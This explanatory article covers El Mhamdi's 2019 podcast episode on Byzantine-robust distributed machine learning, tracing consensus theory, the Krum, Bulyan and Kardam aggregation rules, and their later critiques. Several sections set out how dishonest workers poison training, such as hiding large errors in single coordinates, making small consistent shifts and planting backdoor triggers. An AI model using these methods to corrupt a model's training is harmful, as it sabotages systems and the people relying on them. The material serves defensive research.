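# El Mahdi El Mhamdi on Byzantine-robust learning and data poisoning: the 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast

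## The episode and the Byzantine generals' problem

Byzantine-robust machine learning is the study of how to train a model when some of the machines or people contributing to the training send false information. The name comes from distributed computing, the study of computers working together over a network, where a Byzantine participant may behave in any way, including lying and colluding with other liars. The problem matters in practice because large models are trained on many machines at once, and recommendation systems learn from the behaviour of users whom nobody has vetted.

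El Mahdi El Mhamdi, one of the first researchers in the field, explained it to a general audience in a conversation with Lucas Perry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The institute released the conversation as *The Byzantine Generals' Problem, Poisoning, and Distributed Machine Learning* (2019), the ninth episode of the AI Alignment Podcast, on 30 January. Perry had recorded it earlier that month in Puerto Rico, at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AI as broadly capable as a human being). Gronlund's *Beneficial AGI 2019* (2019) lists El Mhamdi on two of the conference's panels, including one on who or what should be in control.

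He was then in the fourth year of a doctorate at EPFL, the Swiss federal technical university in Lausanne. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019), he had moved from condensed-matter physics to computer science. He now works at École Polytechnique, near Paris, and still writes on the subject, as in Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues' *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026).

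His group began by asking what it takes to guarantee that training converges (settles down) when some contributors lie. In the episode he approaches this through the older question of whether a group that contains liars can agree on anything.

### Three generals and one liar

Three generals of the Byzantine army surround a city. Each has gathered his own intelligence and leans towards attack or retreat. They exchange votes by messenger and follow the majority, because a general who attacks alone will lose. Suppose A favours attack, B favours retreat, and the city has bribed C. C tells A that he will attack and tells B that he will retreat. A counts two votes to one for attack and B counts two to one for retreat, so A attacks alone.

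A and B could compare what C told them. B reports that C voted to retreat, whereas A heard C vote to attack. A now knows that somebody is lying, but either C told them different things, or C was honest and B is misreporting him. A cannot tell which from the messages, and B likewise cannot tell whether C or A is lying.

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease gave the puzzle its standard form. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal it must be the order he sent. With two lieutenants and one traitor this is impossible. Say Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 claims to have heard "retreat". If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, Lieutenant 1 must attack. If the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 1 sees exactly the same messages, so he attacks in that case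 too. By the same reasoning a loyal Lieutenant 2 who hears "retreat" must retreat. A treacherous commander who sends one order to each therefore splits them. (Leslie Lamport explained in a note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that he told it as a story because another problem, about philosophers at a dinner table, had drawn more attention than it deserved.)

The result extends to larger groups by a simulation argument. Suppose some method let 3f generals cope with f traitors. Three generals could then use it by each simulating f of them. A single traitor among the three would control only f of the simulated generals, so the method would also work for three generals and one traitor, which is impossible. Coping with f traitors therefore requires at least 3f + 1 generals.

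That number is also enough. Suppose there are four generals and one is a traitor. The lieutenants tell one another what order the commander gave them, and each takes the majority. If the traitor is a lieutenant, each loyal lieutenant has two true copies of the order and one false one. If the traitor is the commander, the three loyal lieutenants all have the same three values, so they reach the same decision.

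El Mhamdi's figures agree with this. He says a group of a hundred generals can survive 33 liars but not 34. His illustration divides the 66 honest generals evenly, so each general who favours retreat faces 33 honest opponents and 34 liars, and most of those against him are lying. This conveys the intuition, but the proof depends on the simulation argument. Lamport and colleagues also showed that more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal even if they only need to attack within ten minutes of one another.

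All of this assumes unsigned messages, a condition El Mhamdi mentions in passing. If nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter what he signed, B can no longer invent a vote for C. If C signs two contradictory votes, A and B can expose him by comparing them. Lamport and colleagues give a signed-message method that works for any number of traitors, so three generals can cope with one traitor.

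### When messages may be late

Whether or not messages are signed, these methods need a way to detect that one is missing. El Mhamdi points out that he had implicitly assumed bounded delays in his story, meaning that every horseman arrives within a known time. In an asynchronous setting, which has no such limit, a general who has heard nothing cannot know whether to keep waiting.

In the published transcript, El Mhamdi says that consensus is impossible with "a synchronous communication". He must have said "asynchronous", since the 1982 methods solve the synchronous case, and the transcriber seems to have misheard him. His lecture slides, *Robust Distributed Learning*, correctly place the impossibility "in asynchrony with one single crashed worker".

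In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that when delays have no limit, no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus if even one participant may crash without warning. Their model assumes that no participant lies and no message is lost. El Mhamdi speaks of horsemen dying on the road, but the theorem holds even if every horseman arrives, as long as the journey may take arbitrarily long.

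The proof has two steps. First, some starting position is open, meaning that the group could still decide on either 0 or 1. Second, from any open position, some order of message deliveries leads to another open position, even though every message eventually arrives. Repeating the second step keeps the group undecided forever.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but practical systems are still possible. Fischer and colleagues name two ways around it. One is to make more realistic assumptions about timing, and the other is to require less of the protocol, for example only that it finish with probability 1.

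Banks and shared documents depend on this kind of agreement. If one holder of a joint account with $100 adds $10 while another withdraws 10%, the balance ends at $99 if the deposit is processed first and $100 if the withdrawal is, so all the bank's machines must agree on the order.

### From generals to gradients

A machine learning model contains a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Their number is the dimension, d. Training reduces the model's error using the gradient, a list of d numbers that gives the direction in which the error grows fastest. Each step moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. Computing the exact gradient over all the data would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random sample at every step.

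Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe the usual way of sharing this work among machines. A server holds the parameters and sends them to n workers. Each worker draws a sample of data, estimates the gradient and sends the estimate back. The server combines the n estimates by a formula, the aggregation rule F, and updates the model:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × F(V₁, …, Vₙ)

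Here V₁ to Vₙ are the workers' vectors, up to f of which may come from Byzantine workers and take any value. The usual F is the plain average, which a single Byzantine worker can set to any value. In his slides, El Mhamdi counts any source of gradients as a worker, including a social media account.

Blanchard and colleagues considered two ways for the workers to use a classical agreement protocol, and saw a problem with each. The workers could agree on a sample of data and then each compute the update from it, but they would all repeat the same heavy calculation, so there would be no point in sharing the work. Or they could agree on the update itself, but then they could not check that whoever proposed it had computed it from real data.

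El Mhamdi argues that learning is easier than agreement in one respect and much harder in another. It is easier because the participants know what they are looking for. An honest general may have good reasons to attack or to retreat, so an unusual vote is not evidence of treachery. Honest gradients all estimate the same quantity, the slope of the error at the current parameters, so they cluster around it. If most workers are honest, the server can tell from the cluster what a legitimate vector looks like. Later theory supports him. Bareilles and colleagues credit a 2021 paper that El Mhamdi co-wrote with proving that robust distributed learning of this kind is equivalent to estimating the mean of the honest vectors without knowing which ones are honest. The advantage shrinks when workers hold different kinds of data, because honest gradients then differ more from one another.

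The server also prevents the trick that defeated the three generals. C won by telling A and B different things, but a worker that reports only to one reliable server can't send conflicting messages to different recipients.

### Agreement in a billion dimensions

El Mhamdi says learning is harder because of d, the number of components in a gradient. Generals choose between two options, while a gradient may have billions of components. He cites a 2013 paper by Hammurabi Mendes and Maurice Herlihy on approximate agreement among vectors. Ghinea and Liu-Zhang's *SoK* defines approximate agreement as a relaxation of consensus in which honest parties must end with values that are close together and within the range of the honest inputs. For vectors, "within the range" usually means inside the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the honest inputs.

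El Mhamdi takes two claims from the paper. One is that the number of participants must exceed the number of dimensions, d, times the number of liars, so that 100 liars and a billion dimensions call for at least 100 billion participants. This is correct. Vaidya and Garg (2013) independently reached similar results in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, which gives exact bounds for n participants and f liars. When d is 2 or more, exact agreement with bounded delays requires n ≥ (d + 1)f + 1, and approximate agreement without bounded delays requires n ≥ (d + 2)f + 1. With El Mhamdi's figures, the minimums are 100,000,000,101 and 100,000,000,201 participants.

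The case of two dimensions shows where the bound comes from. Suppose three participants, one of them a liar, report points that form a triangle. Any corner might be the false one, so a safe answer would have to lie on all three sides of the triangle at once, which is impossible. With a fourth participant, a safe answer always exists. If the four points form a convex quadrilateral, for example, the point where its diagonals cross lies within the triangle formed by any three corners. Vaidya and Garg extend the argument to d dimensions, where d + 1 points can leave no safe answer and d + 2 always leave one.

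Agreeing on each coordinate separately does not avoid the bound. In an example from the same paper, three honest participants hold the probability vectors (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). Coordinate-by-coordinate agreement could produce (1/6, 1/6, 1/6). Each coordinate is within the range of the honest participants' values, but the result is not a probability vector because its coordinates add up to one half.

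El Mhamdi also claims, incorrectly, that agreement among n participants in d dimensions requires at least n^d computations per participant. His 2017 paper with Blanchard and colleagues gives n^d only as the order of the computation required by Mendes and Herlihy's algorithm, which does not prove that every algorithm requires as much. Vaidya and Garg describe a method for exact agreement in which the computation, for any fixed number of liars, grows only polynomially in n and d. With one liar, 1,000 dimensions and 1,002 participants, their method requires solving a linear programme with about two million constraints, whereas n^d would be a number with about 3,000 digits.

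This helps very little in practice. The method has to consider every way of leaving out f participants, and with 100 liars among 100 billion there are roughly 10^942 ways. *Validated Byzantine Asynchronous Multidimensional Approximate Agreement* (Dotan, Stern and Zohar, 2022) also describes both early solutions to the asynchronous problem as requiring exponential computation. El Mhamdi was right that nobody could train a large model this way, but only the bound on participants has been proven necessary.

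He concluded that robust learning should abandon agreement: "we're not even doing approximate agreement." That works as long as there is a server everyone can rely on. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) studies training without such a server, where each participant sends its gradient to all the others and updates its own copy of the model. Liars can use C's trick to make honest participants collect different sets of gradients. The copies then diverge unless the participants run some form of approximate agreement in every round. El Mhamdi later came to this view too, and one of the agreement methods the paper tests is from his later work.

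Cambus and colleagues agree with him about the older methods. Staying inside the honest convex hull is impossible when n ≤ d, as is the case in machine learning, and they call that approach "only of theoretical interest". *Improved Solutions for Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Centroid Computation* (2023) notes that even when staying inside the hull is possible, the proposed rules for choosing a point there can give one whose distance from the honest average is arbitrarily large relative to the best achievable error.

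Cambus and colleagues use a weaker requirement. They replace the hull with a box, so each coordinate of the result only has to lie between the lowest and highest honest values. The vector (1/6, 1/6, 1/6) from the earlier example would meet this requirement. Accepting it would be a serious fault if the vectors were probabilities, but it is tolerable for gradients, whose components need not add up to a fixed total. In each sub-round, a participant trims the extreme values in every coordinate to get a box it can trust. It then computes the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to a set of vectors) of every subset that could be all honest, draws a second box around those medians, and moves to the middle of the overlap between the two boxes.

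The participants provably converge, and the number of liars they can tolerate no longer shrinks as d grows. The guarantee on quality is weaker, since the error in estimating the honest geometric median can be up to 2√d times the best achievable, a factor of about 63,000 at a billion dimensions. The number of subsets also grows quickly, from 10 for one possible liar among ten participants to about 3 × 10^26 for 33 among a hundred. The experiments used only ten participants, one of them Byzantine, holding different mixes of data. The box method with the geometric median reached more than 78% accuracy in every setting tested.

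## How Krum and Bulyan replace the average

In the Future of Life Institute episode, El Mhamdi uses salaries to explain the weakness of averaging. If a billionaire walks into a room of academics who earn a few thousand dollars each, he says, averaging makes it look like a room of millionaires. With four academics on $5,000 and a newcomer on $1 billion, the average is about $200 million, but the median, the middle value once the salaries are ranked, is still $5,000.

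A server that averages gradients has the same weakness, and Blanchard and colleagues proved it in one line. Suppose the server combines the workers' vectors in any weighted sum, λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ, with no weight equal to zero. Worker n is Byzantine and wants the result to be some vector U. It sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

A malicious worker can send a value that cancels the honest contributions and makes the average exactly what it wants. For example, if five honest workers send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5, a sixth can make the average −10 by sending −65.6. Weighting the workers differently doesn't help unless the server knows which worker to give a weight of zero.

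The proof assumes that the liar sees the honest vectors before sending its own. Blanchard and colleagues assume this throughout, and also that liars know the aggregation rule. A liar without that knowledge could not make the result exactly U, but could still ruin training by sending an enormous vector.

A median works for salaries because they can be ranked from lowest to highest, but vectors cannot. El Mhamdi describes two substitutes. The component-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the vectors, and a server can only approximate it because it has no closed formula. Krum, his group's first rule, resembles the geometric median more than the component-wise one.

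### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues began with two simpler ideas. One was to pick the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This works against one liar but not against two. Suppose two liars join the five honest workers above, and one sends −50 while the other sends −7.4, the average of all seven values. The average of a set has the smallest total squared distance to its members, so the server picks −7.4.

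The other idea was to check every group of n − f vectors and trust the most tightly packed one. This is more robust, but there are too many groups to check. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) gives the example of 57 workers, 27 of them Byzantine. At a billion groups per second, a single update would take more than five months.

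Krum, which takes its name from a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire, measures distances but ignores vectors that are far away. It requires n > 2f + 2. At each update the server does three things:

1. It computes the squared distance between every pair of vectors.
2. It scores each vector by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours.
3. It updates the model with the lowest-scoring vector and discards the rest.

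The five honest values stay the same, but both liars now send −50. With n = 7 and f = 2, each score is based on three neighbours.

| Value sent | Three nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.29 |
| 1.0 | 1.1, 0.8, 1.2 | 0.09 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 1.2 | 1.1, 1.0, 1.5 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 0.50 |
| −50 (each liar) | −50, 0.8, 1.0 | 5,181.64 |

The average of the seven values is about −13.5. Krum returns 1.0.

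Scoring each vector against only its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours excludes outliers but still prevents liars from scoring well just by agreeing with each other. A liar has at most f − 1 accomplices, so at least two of the neighbours in its score are honest, and it can't score well without being close to them. An honest worker's score leaves out f + 1 of the other vectors. At least one of those is honest, so every neighbour it counts, even a liar, is no further away than some honest vector. The proof uses this to limit how far the winning vector can be from the true gradient, so Krum may still choose a liar's vector, but only one that resembles the honest ones.

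The formal guarantee requires the chosen vector to point, on average, in roughly the same direction as the true gradient g, meaning its inner product with g is at least (1 − sin α)‖g‖² for some angle α below 90 degrees. Its random fluctuations must also stay within limits set by those of the honest gradients. Training then converges under the usual conditions on the error function.

The theorem assumes that the server is reliable, that messages arrive on time, and that honest workers draw their samples independently from the same data. It also requires that η(n, f) × s < ‖g‖, where s, the noise, is the typical distance between an honest gradient and the true gradient g, and η is a factor that grows with the number of workers n and liars f. For seven workers, two of them liars, η is about 7.3, so the noise must be below roughly a seventh of the gradient's length. The honest values in the table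 vary by nearly a quarter of their average, so the theorem does not cover this example, although Krum handles it well. Workers can halve the noise by using four times as much data for each gradient. But the true gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, which makes the condition harder to meet.

The version of the paper that appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, added experiments on two small datasets, MNIST (60,000 images of handwritten digits) and a set of 4,601 emails to sort into spam and non-spam. In the reviews NeurIPS published, one reviewer noted that Krum lagged far behind averaging when nobody attacked, and helped only once a third of the workers were Byzantine. Another asked why honest workers computed each gradient from just three examples, and why one comparison stopped at round 500, early in training. The experiments support the claim that Krum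 withstands attacks that ruin an average, but they are weak evidence for switching to it when there are few attackers.

Krum is slow partly because it discards every gradient but one. Blanchard and colleagues therefore also proposed MultiKrum, which averages the m lowest-scoring vectors. In the example, m = 5 gives 1.12, exactly the average of the honest values. The experiments used m = n − f, and the second reviewer objected that this requires knowing how many workers are honest. That seems unfair, since Krum already needs a value of f to decide how many neighbours to count. But nobody had proved MultiKrum robust, which was a real gap.

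### Why convergence is not enough

In the Future of Life Institute episode, El Mhamdi says that "convergence is not enough." The error of a neural network, plotted against its parameters, looks like a landscape with many valleys of different depths. A proof of convergence shows only that training will settle in one of them, and a dishonest participant may be able to steer it into a bad one.

El Mhamdi and colleagues found that high dimension makes this possible. Suppose honest gradients vary by about ε in each of d coordinates. Two honest gradients are then typically √(2d) × ε apart. A liar who sends the average of the honest gradients is closer to each of them, at a distance of about √d × ε. Because a rule based only on total distance can't distinguish many small differences from one large one, the liar can add an error of about √d × ε to a single coordinate before it looks more distant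 than an honest worker.

√d is about 280 for the paper's small network trained on MNIST, which has about 80,000 parameters, and about 32,000 for a model with a billion parameters.

El Mhamdi illustrates the attack with three axes. The honest workers agree on axis three and disagree slightly on axes one and two. The attacker adds up the small disagreements and deviates by the total on axis three. At one point he says this deviation can be d times ε, which would be right if the server measured distance by adding up the differences in each coordinate. Krum uses ordinary Euclidean distance, so the correct figure is √d times ε, as he says elsewhere in the interview. He also says that the attacker uses linear regression to find the best direction, but in the paper the attacker can pick any coordinate and uses the regression to estimate how large an error the rule will accept.

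Measuring distance by the largest difference in any coordinate would expose a single large error, but the liar could still escape detection by shifting every coordinate a little.

The tests used two networks, the one for MNIST and another with about a million parameters for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. El Mhamdi's "100,000 parameters or less" fits only the first. On MNIST, 27 Byzantine workers, the most that Krum allows, joined 30 honest ones. The Byzantine workers attacked for only the first 50 rounds, but this pushed the model into a region that it could not escape in the next 950 rounds. At round 1,000, the model was still useless under both Krum and a rule that picks the submitted vector with the smallest total distance to the others.

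On CIFAR-10, the attack continued throughout training, with 21 honest workers and 18 Byzantine ones. Krum's accuracy at round 1,000 was 33% lower than with honest gradients alone, and the other rule produced no useful model. The exhaustive search for the tightest group resisted the attack on both datasets, but with only 11 workers.

El Mhamdi contrasts these results with an optimistic paper by Anna Choromanska, Yann LeCun and others, which he summarises as saying that the local minima of deep networks are all about equally good. That may be true of the minima that ordinary training reaches, but an attacker can look for worse ones. El Mhamdi and colleagues also say that one Byzantine worker is enough for such an attack. Nearly half the workers in these tests were Byzantine, so that stronger claim rests on the theory.

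### Bulyan

Their answer was Bulyan, named after a Byzantine general who betrayed the empire. It combines the two kinds of median from the episode. The server first runs Krum (or a similar rule) repeatedly, setting aside the gradient it selects each time, until it has n − 2f gradients. For each coordinate, it then finds the median of these gradients' values and averages the n − 4f values closest to that median. With 39 workers and f = 9, Krum selects 21 gradients, and each coordinate of the update is the average of the three values closest to the median.

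The distance test removes vectors that are far away as a whole, and the coordinate test removes a large error hidden in a single component. Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3 so that honest gradients form a majority of those Krum selects. Among seven workers, Krum can tolerate two Byzantine ones, but Bulyan only one. El Mhamdi's statement that three-quarters of the workers must be reliable is therefore correct to within about one worker.

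In return, Bulyan reduces a liar's leeway in any one coordinate by a factor of about √d. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that each coordinate of the result stays, on average, within a distance of order s/√d of any honest worker's value, where s is again the typical noise in a whole gradient. If the noise is spread evenly over the coordinates, s/√d is the ordinary disagreement between honest workers in one coordinate.

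The next tests used 30 honest and 9 Byzantine workers on both datasets. On MNIST, Krum and the other distance rule failed again at a high learning rate (the size of each training step), even though Byzantine workers now made up less than a quarter of the total. At a lower rate, both rules withstood the attack but learned very slowly. Bulyan was as accurate as an average of the honest gradients alone, and on CIFAR-10 it was the only rule that the attack did not affect. This is a good result, but Bulyan was designed to stop this attack. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019) later produced a faster variant, Multi-Bulyan, which uses more of the honest gradients.

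### Small lies and unlike data

Within weeks of the episode, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) presented a different attack in *A Little Is Enough*. They questioned an assumption behind all these defences, that an attacker has to make a large change to do harm. Their attackers made small changes to many parameters, in a consistent direction and within the normal spread of honest values, without needing to see what the honest workers had sent.

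With a fifth of the workers corrupt, which is within Bulyan's limit, the CIFAR-10 model lost 66% of its accuracy under Krum and 52% under Bulyan. A trimmed mean, which drops extreme values in each coordinate, lost 45%. Plain averaging did best, losing 28%, because the honest workers' values diluted the false ones. However, a single corrupt worker can still defeat averaging with a cruder attack. Baruch and colleagues also used small changes to plant backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model give the attacker's chosen answer, with little effect on its ordinary accuracy.

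Bulyan's bound still holds, but it allows a malicious worker to shift each coordinate by about as much as an honest worker's error, which is enough to do damage. Honest errors point in random directions and cancel out over many rounds, whereas a bias that always points the same way accumulates. The theorems assume the noise is low enough to keep such a bias small relative to the gradient, but real training often doesn't meet this condition.

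One response was to reduce the noise. *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (2020) notes that robust rules need the variance of honest gradients to be small relative to their size. It has each worker send a running average of its recent gradients, known as momentum, instead of the latest one. Random errors partly cancel, so the honest vectors lie closer together and a false vector must be closer to them to escape detection.

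Another response was nearest-neighbour mixing, which blends the vectors before the server chooses among them. Bareilles and colleagues list it among the methods that can strengthen an existing rule. The server replaces each vector with the average of the n − f vectors nearest to it, including the vector itself. In the example with seven workers, all five honest values become 1.12 and both dishonest values become about −19.4, so any sensible rule will then return 1.12.

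Mixing also helps when honest workers hold different kinds of data, a case that the original theorems exclude. Suppose each worker has images of only one digit. The honest gradients point in ten directions, and Krum picks one of them at each step and discards the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2022) shows that with unlike data the existing rules can fail to converge even when every worker is honest. Its remedy, bucketing, puts the gradients into small random groups, averages each group, and applies the rule to the averages, which resemble one another more than the individual gradients do. The groups have to be small because one dishonest worker corrupts the average of its whole group. With bucketing, Krum and both kinds of median become provably robust.

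### The proof for MultiKrum

Differences in honest workers' data also limit how accurate any rule can be. Suppose that 90 of 100 workers send 0 and ten send 1, and that up to ten may be sending false values. If the ten sending 1 are dishonest, the right answer, which is the average of the honest workers' values, is 0. If they are honest but have unusual data, and ten of the workers sending 0 are dishonest, the right answer is 1/9. The server receives the same numbers in both cases. If it outputs 0, as it should when 90 workers agree exactly, it will be wrong by 1/9 in the second case.

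Bareilles and colleagues turn this into a measure of robustness. Their coefficient is the worst-case value of the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average, divided by the average squared distance of the honest vectors from that average. A rule is robust if its coefficient is finite, and a smaller coefficient is better. In the example, the squared error is 1/81 and the spread is 8/81, which gives a ratio of 0.125. No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f).

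Using this definition, which does not require honest workers to share the same data, Bareilles and colleagues gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, nine years after Blanchard and colleagues proposed the method. The proof uses the fact that a vector with a low score must be close to many others. Any n − f neighbours include at least n − 2f honest vectors, so a low-scoring vector is also close to the honest average. Averaging many such vectors reduces the error contributed by any dishonest ones among them.

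For 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, the proof shows that MultiKrum's coefficient is at most about 2.6 when m = n − f. Krum's is at most 6.6, slightly better than the 6.75 from earlier work. The paper also shows that MultiKrum's coefficient is at least 0.5 and Krum's at least 1.2. Because these ranges overlap, the theory does not yet establish which rule is more robust in this case. In practice, MultiKrum was both more robust and faster in the experiments that Bareilles and colleagues cite. Flower, a software framework for training across many devices, implements Krum as a special case of MultiKrum (*Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.krum*).

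## Late updates, faulty servers and the cost of protection

Krum and Bulyan compare gradients that the workers computed from the same version of the model, so the server has to wait for its workers in every round. In the podcast, El Mhamdi imagines training a model on smartphones all over the world. Their connections vary, and a server that waits for all of them is limited by the slowest phone. He would rather let the server update the model whenever a gradient arrives, which is called asynchronous training.

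The difficulty is that a phone with a poor connection sends a correct gradient for a model that the server has since replaced. Suppose a model has one parameter, x, and its error is x²/2, so the gradient at any point is simply x. A slow phone receives the model at x = 10 and computes a gradient of 10. Meanwhile, faster phones bring x down to 1. If the server then applies the late gradient with a step size of 0.5, x jumps to −4, further from the minimum than before. A malicious phone could send the same 10 on purpose. The server can't check it against other gradients for the current model, because only one has arrived. (In the transcript El Mhamdi says "I can tell" whether an update is late or malicious, but the context requires "can't".)

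### How Kardam filters updates

Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018), in *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)*, proposed a method called Kardam, after the khan who ruled before Krum. It relies on curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the model moves. Where the error surface is nearly flat, the gradient hardly changes and a late one does little harm. Where the surface curves sharply, a late gradient may be badly wrong. Computing the curvature exactly takes about d² operations, so each worker estimates it with a single number that takes only about d:

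ratio = ‖new gradient − previous gradient‖ / ‖new model − previous model‖

When a gradient arrives from a worker, the server does four things:

1. It computes a ratio of its own, dividing the distance between this gradient and the last one it accepted by the distance the model moved in the last update.
2. It ranks the ratios that the workers reported and finds the (n − f)/n quantile. With ten workers and up to three liars, this is the seventh smallest. If the server's own ratio is higher, it rejects the gradient.
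3. It lists the senders of the last 2f accepted gradients and adds the new sender. If any f workers together fill more than f of these 2f + 1 places, it rejects the gradient.
4. It multiplies the gradient by a weight that falls with staleness, the number of updates since the worker received its copy of the model, and then updates the model.

The supplement to *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)* explains why workers gain little by lying about their ratios. With ten workers, three of them lying, the cut-off is the seventh smallest ratio, which stays within the range of honest values. It is the fourth smallest honest ratio if the liars report tiny values, and the largest honest ratio if they report enormous ones.

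In the episode, El Mhamdi says that the server's second step discards the top 30% and the bottom 30% of ratios, whereas the published method discards only the top. A low ratio means a gradient closely resembles the last accepted one, which is normal on a flat part of the error surface. Discarding both ends would leave only 40% of the updates.

The third step is necessary because a lying worker can send gradients faster than the others. Damaskinos and colleagues prove that no method can withstand even one liar if delays have no limit and the server may accept any number of gradients in a row from the same worker. The honest workers' gradients could all be late while the liar's keep arriving, so the server would follow only the liar. A method that avoided this would also solve asynchronous consensus, which Fischer and colleagues proved impossible.

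The limit requires all 2f + 1 senders in the list to be different, because if one worker appears twice, that worker and any f − 1 others on the list already fill f + 1 places. With 100,000 phones and 33,000 possible liars, a phone that has contributed once must wait until 66,000 others have done so. If the liars stay silent, the server has to hear from all but 999 of the 67,000 honest phones before it can use any of them again, so it must again wait for slow phones. Damaskinos and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may be too harsh and can make workers take turns.

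The weights in the last step also favour fast phones. They can be set to 1/(1 + τ), where τ is the staleness, or to e^(−0.2τ). A gradient that is five updates late gets a weight of 0.17 under the first formula and 0.37 under the second. At 20 updates late, the weights are 0.05 and 0.02. In tests on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, training diverged without such weighting. Training was faster with the exponential formula when delays averaged 12 updates, but the first formula did better when delays were longer. El Mhamdi mentions phones that are a thousand updates behind, and both formulas would give them little influence.

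### How much honest work survives

The ratio filter always rejects the highest ratios, so it wastes some work even when every worker is honest. Damaskinos and colleagues prove that the share of useful updates lies between (n − 2f)/(n − f) and (n − f)/n. The share is at the upper bound when all workers are honest, and falls to the lower bound when f dishonest workers send gradients with tiny ratios, which pass the filter, barely move the model and push honest gradients above the cut-off.

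In El Mhamdi's example of 100,000 phones, 33,000 of which send false information, the useful share of the work is between 0.51 and 0.67. In his other example, 20 rogue accounts on a platform with two billion, both bounds are 0.99999999. He uses "slowdown" for the share lost in the first example (a third) and for the share kept in the second (almost one), which makes the comparison hard to follow. He also leaves out the lower bound, so he doesn't mention that the phones could lose about half their work.

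Even the lower bound is somewhat too high. Damaskinos and colleagues define the share relative to all the updates that reach the server, but (n − 2f)/(n − f) divides only by the number from honest workers. The useful share of everything the phones send would be 0.34 under attack. The formulas also ignore the limit on repeat senders.

Damaskinos and colleagues tested Kardam with ten workers, assuming that up to three might send false gradients. With no attack, Kardam rejected 20% to 28% of gradients, in line with the predicted maximum of 30%. When three workers sent the true gradient multiplied by −10, it rejected every false gradient. They did not report how many of the other workers' gradients it rejected during the attack.

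In *Zeno++*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) ran the same attack and measured this. Kardam again rejected all the false gradients, but also nearly 99% of the honest ones. The resulting model was worse than one the server trained alone on 2,500 images. However, four or eight of the ten workers were Byzantine, and Kardam is designed for fewer than a third. Xie and colleagues partly blame an assumption that most gradients in any long enough sequence come from honest workers. That criticism is weaker, because Kardam's limit on repeat senders is meant to ensure an honest majority among the gradients it accepts.

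Yang and Li's *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (2020) contains a fairer test, with only three Byzantine workers among 30. They tried three values for the number of liars that Kardam assumes:

| Liars assumed | Honest gradients rejected | False gradients rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| 8 | 56.5% | 56.4% |
| 14 | 89.1% | 89.1% |

Kardam rejected honest and false gradients at the same rate, so it was no better than rejecting at random, and training failed at every setting. Only the last setting exceeded Kardam's limit of a third. This result is worse for Kardam than that of Xie and colleagues, whose version at least stopped the false gradients. A likely reason for the failure is that the server compares each gradient with the last one it accepted, so once a false gradient gets through, the next false one resembles it and the honest ones do not. Kardam also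 limits repeat senders. With 14 workers assumed to send false gradients, any 29 consecutive updates had to come from different workers, and this rule alone removed 85% of the honest gradients.

Both groups proposed replacements. In Zeno++, the server computes a gradient from a small set of trusted data it holds. It rescales each incoming gradient to the same length as its own and accepts it only if the two point in sufficiently similar directions. This works even when most workers are Byzantine, but it still rejected about half of the honest gradients, and privacy concerns sometimes prevent a server from holding such data.

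Yang and Li's method needs no trusted data. The server assigns the 30 workers to ten buffers, averages the gradients in each, and waits until every buffer has at least one. It then combines the ten averages with a median or another robust rule. Three workers sending false gradients can corrupt at most three of the ten averages. Workers never have to wait for the server. A full run, including momentum, took between 1,191 and 1,289 seconds, compared with 1,172 for ordinary asynchronous training and more than 1,520 for Kardam.

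### The TensorFlow update

El Mhamdi announces in the episode that his colleagues will present "a major update" to TensorFlow, Google's open-source machine learning framework, in March 2019. The update would replace every average with Krum, Bulyan and, soon, Kardam. *AGGREGATHOR*, which Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues published at the SysML conference that year, describes a separate EPFL framework built around TensorFlow. The framework offers MultiKrum and Bulyan but not Kardam, and it assumes a trustworthy server. An appendix to the paper contains a proof that training with MultiKrum converges. Bareilles and colleagues' proof, under a broader definition of robustness, came seven years later.

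By default, any machine in a TensorFlow cluster could run operations on any other, so a malicious worker could overwrite the model's parameters whatever aggregation rule the server used. AggregaThor includes a patch that makes the server reject such operations.

The tests used 19 workers and a network with 1.75 million parameters. With no attack, ordinary TensorFlow reached half its final accuracy in 3 minutes 9 seconds. MultiKrum took 19% longer (about 36 seconds) and Bulyan took 43% longer (about 81 seconds). When one worker sent corrupted data, ordinary TensorFlow failed to converge, while AggregaThor learned almost as well as if there had been no attack.

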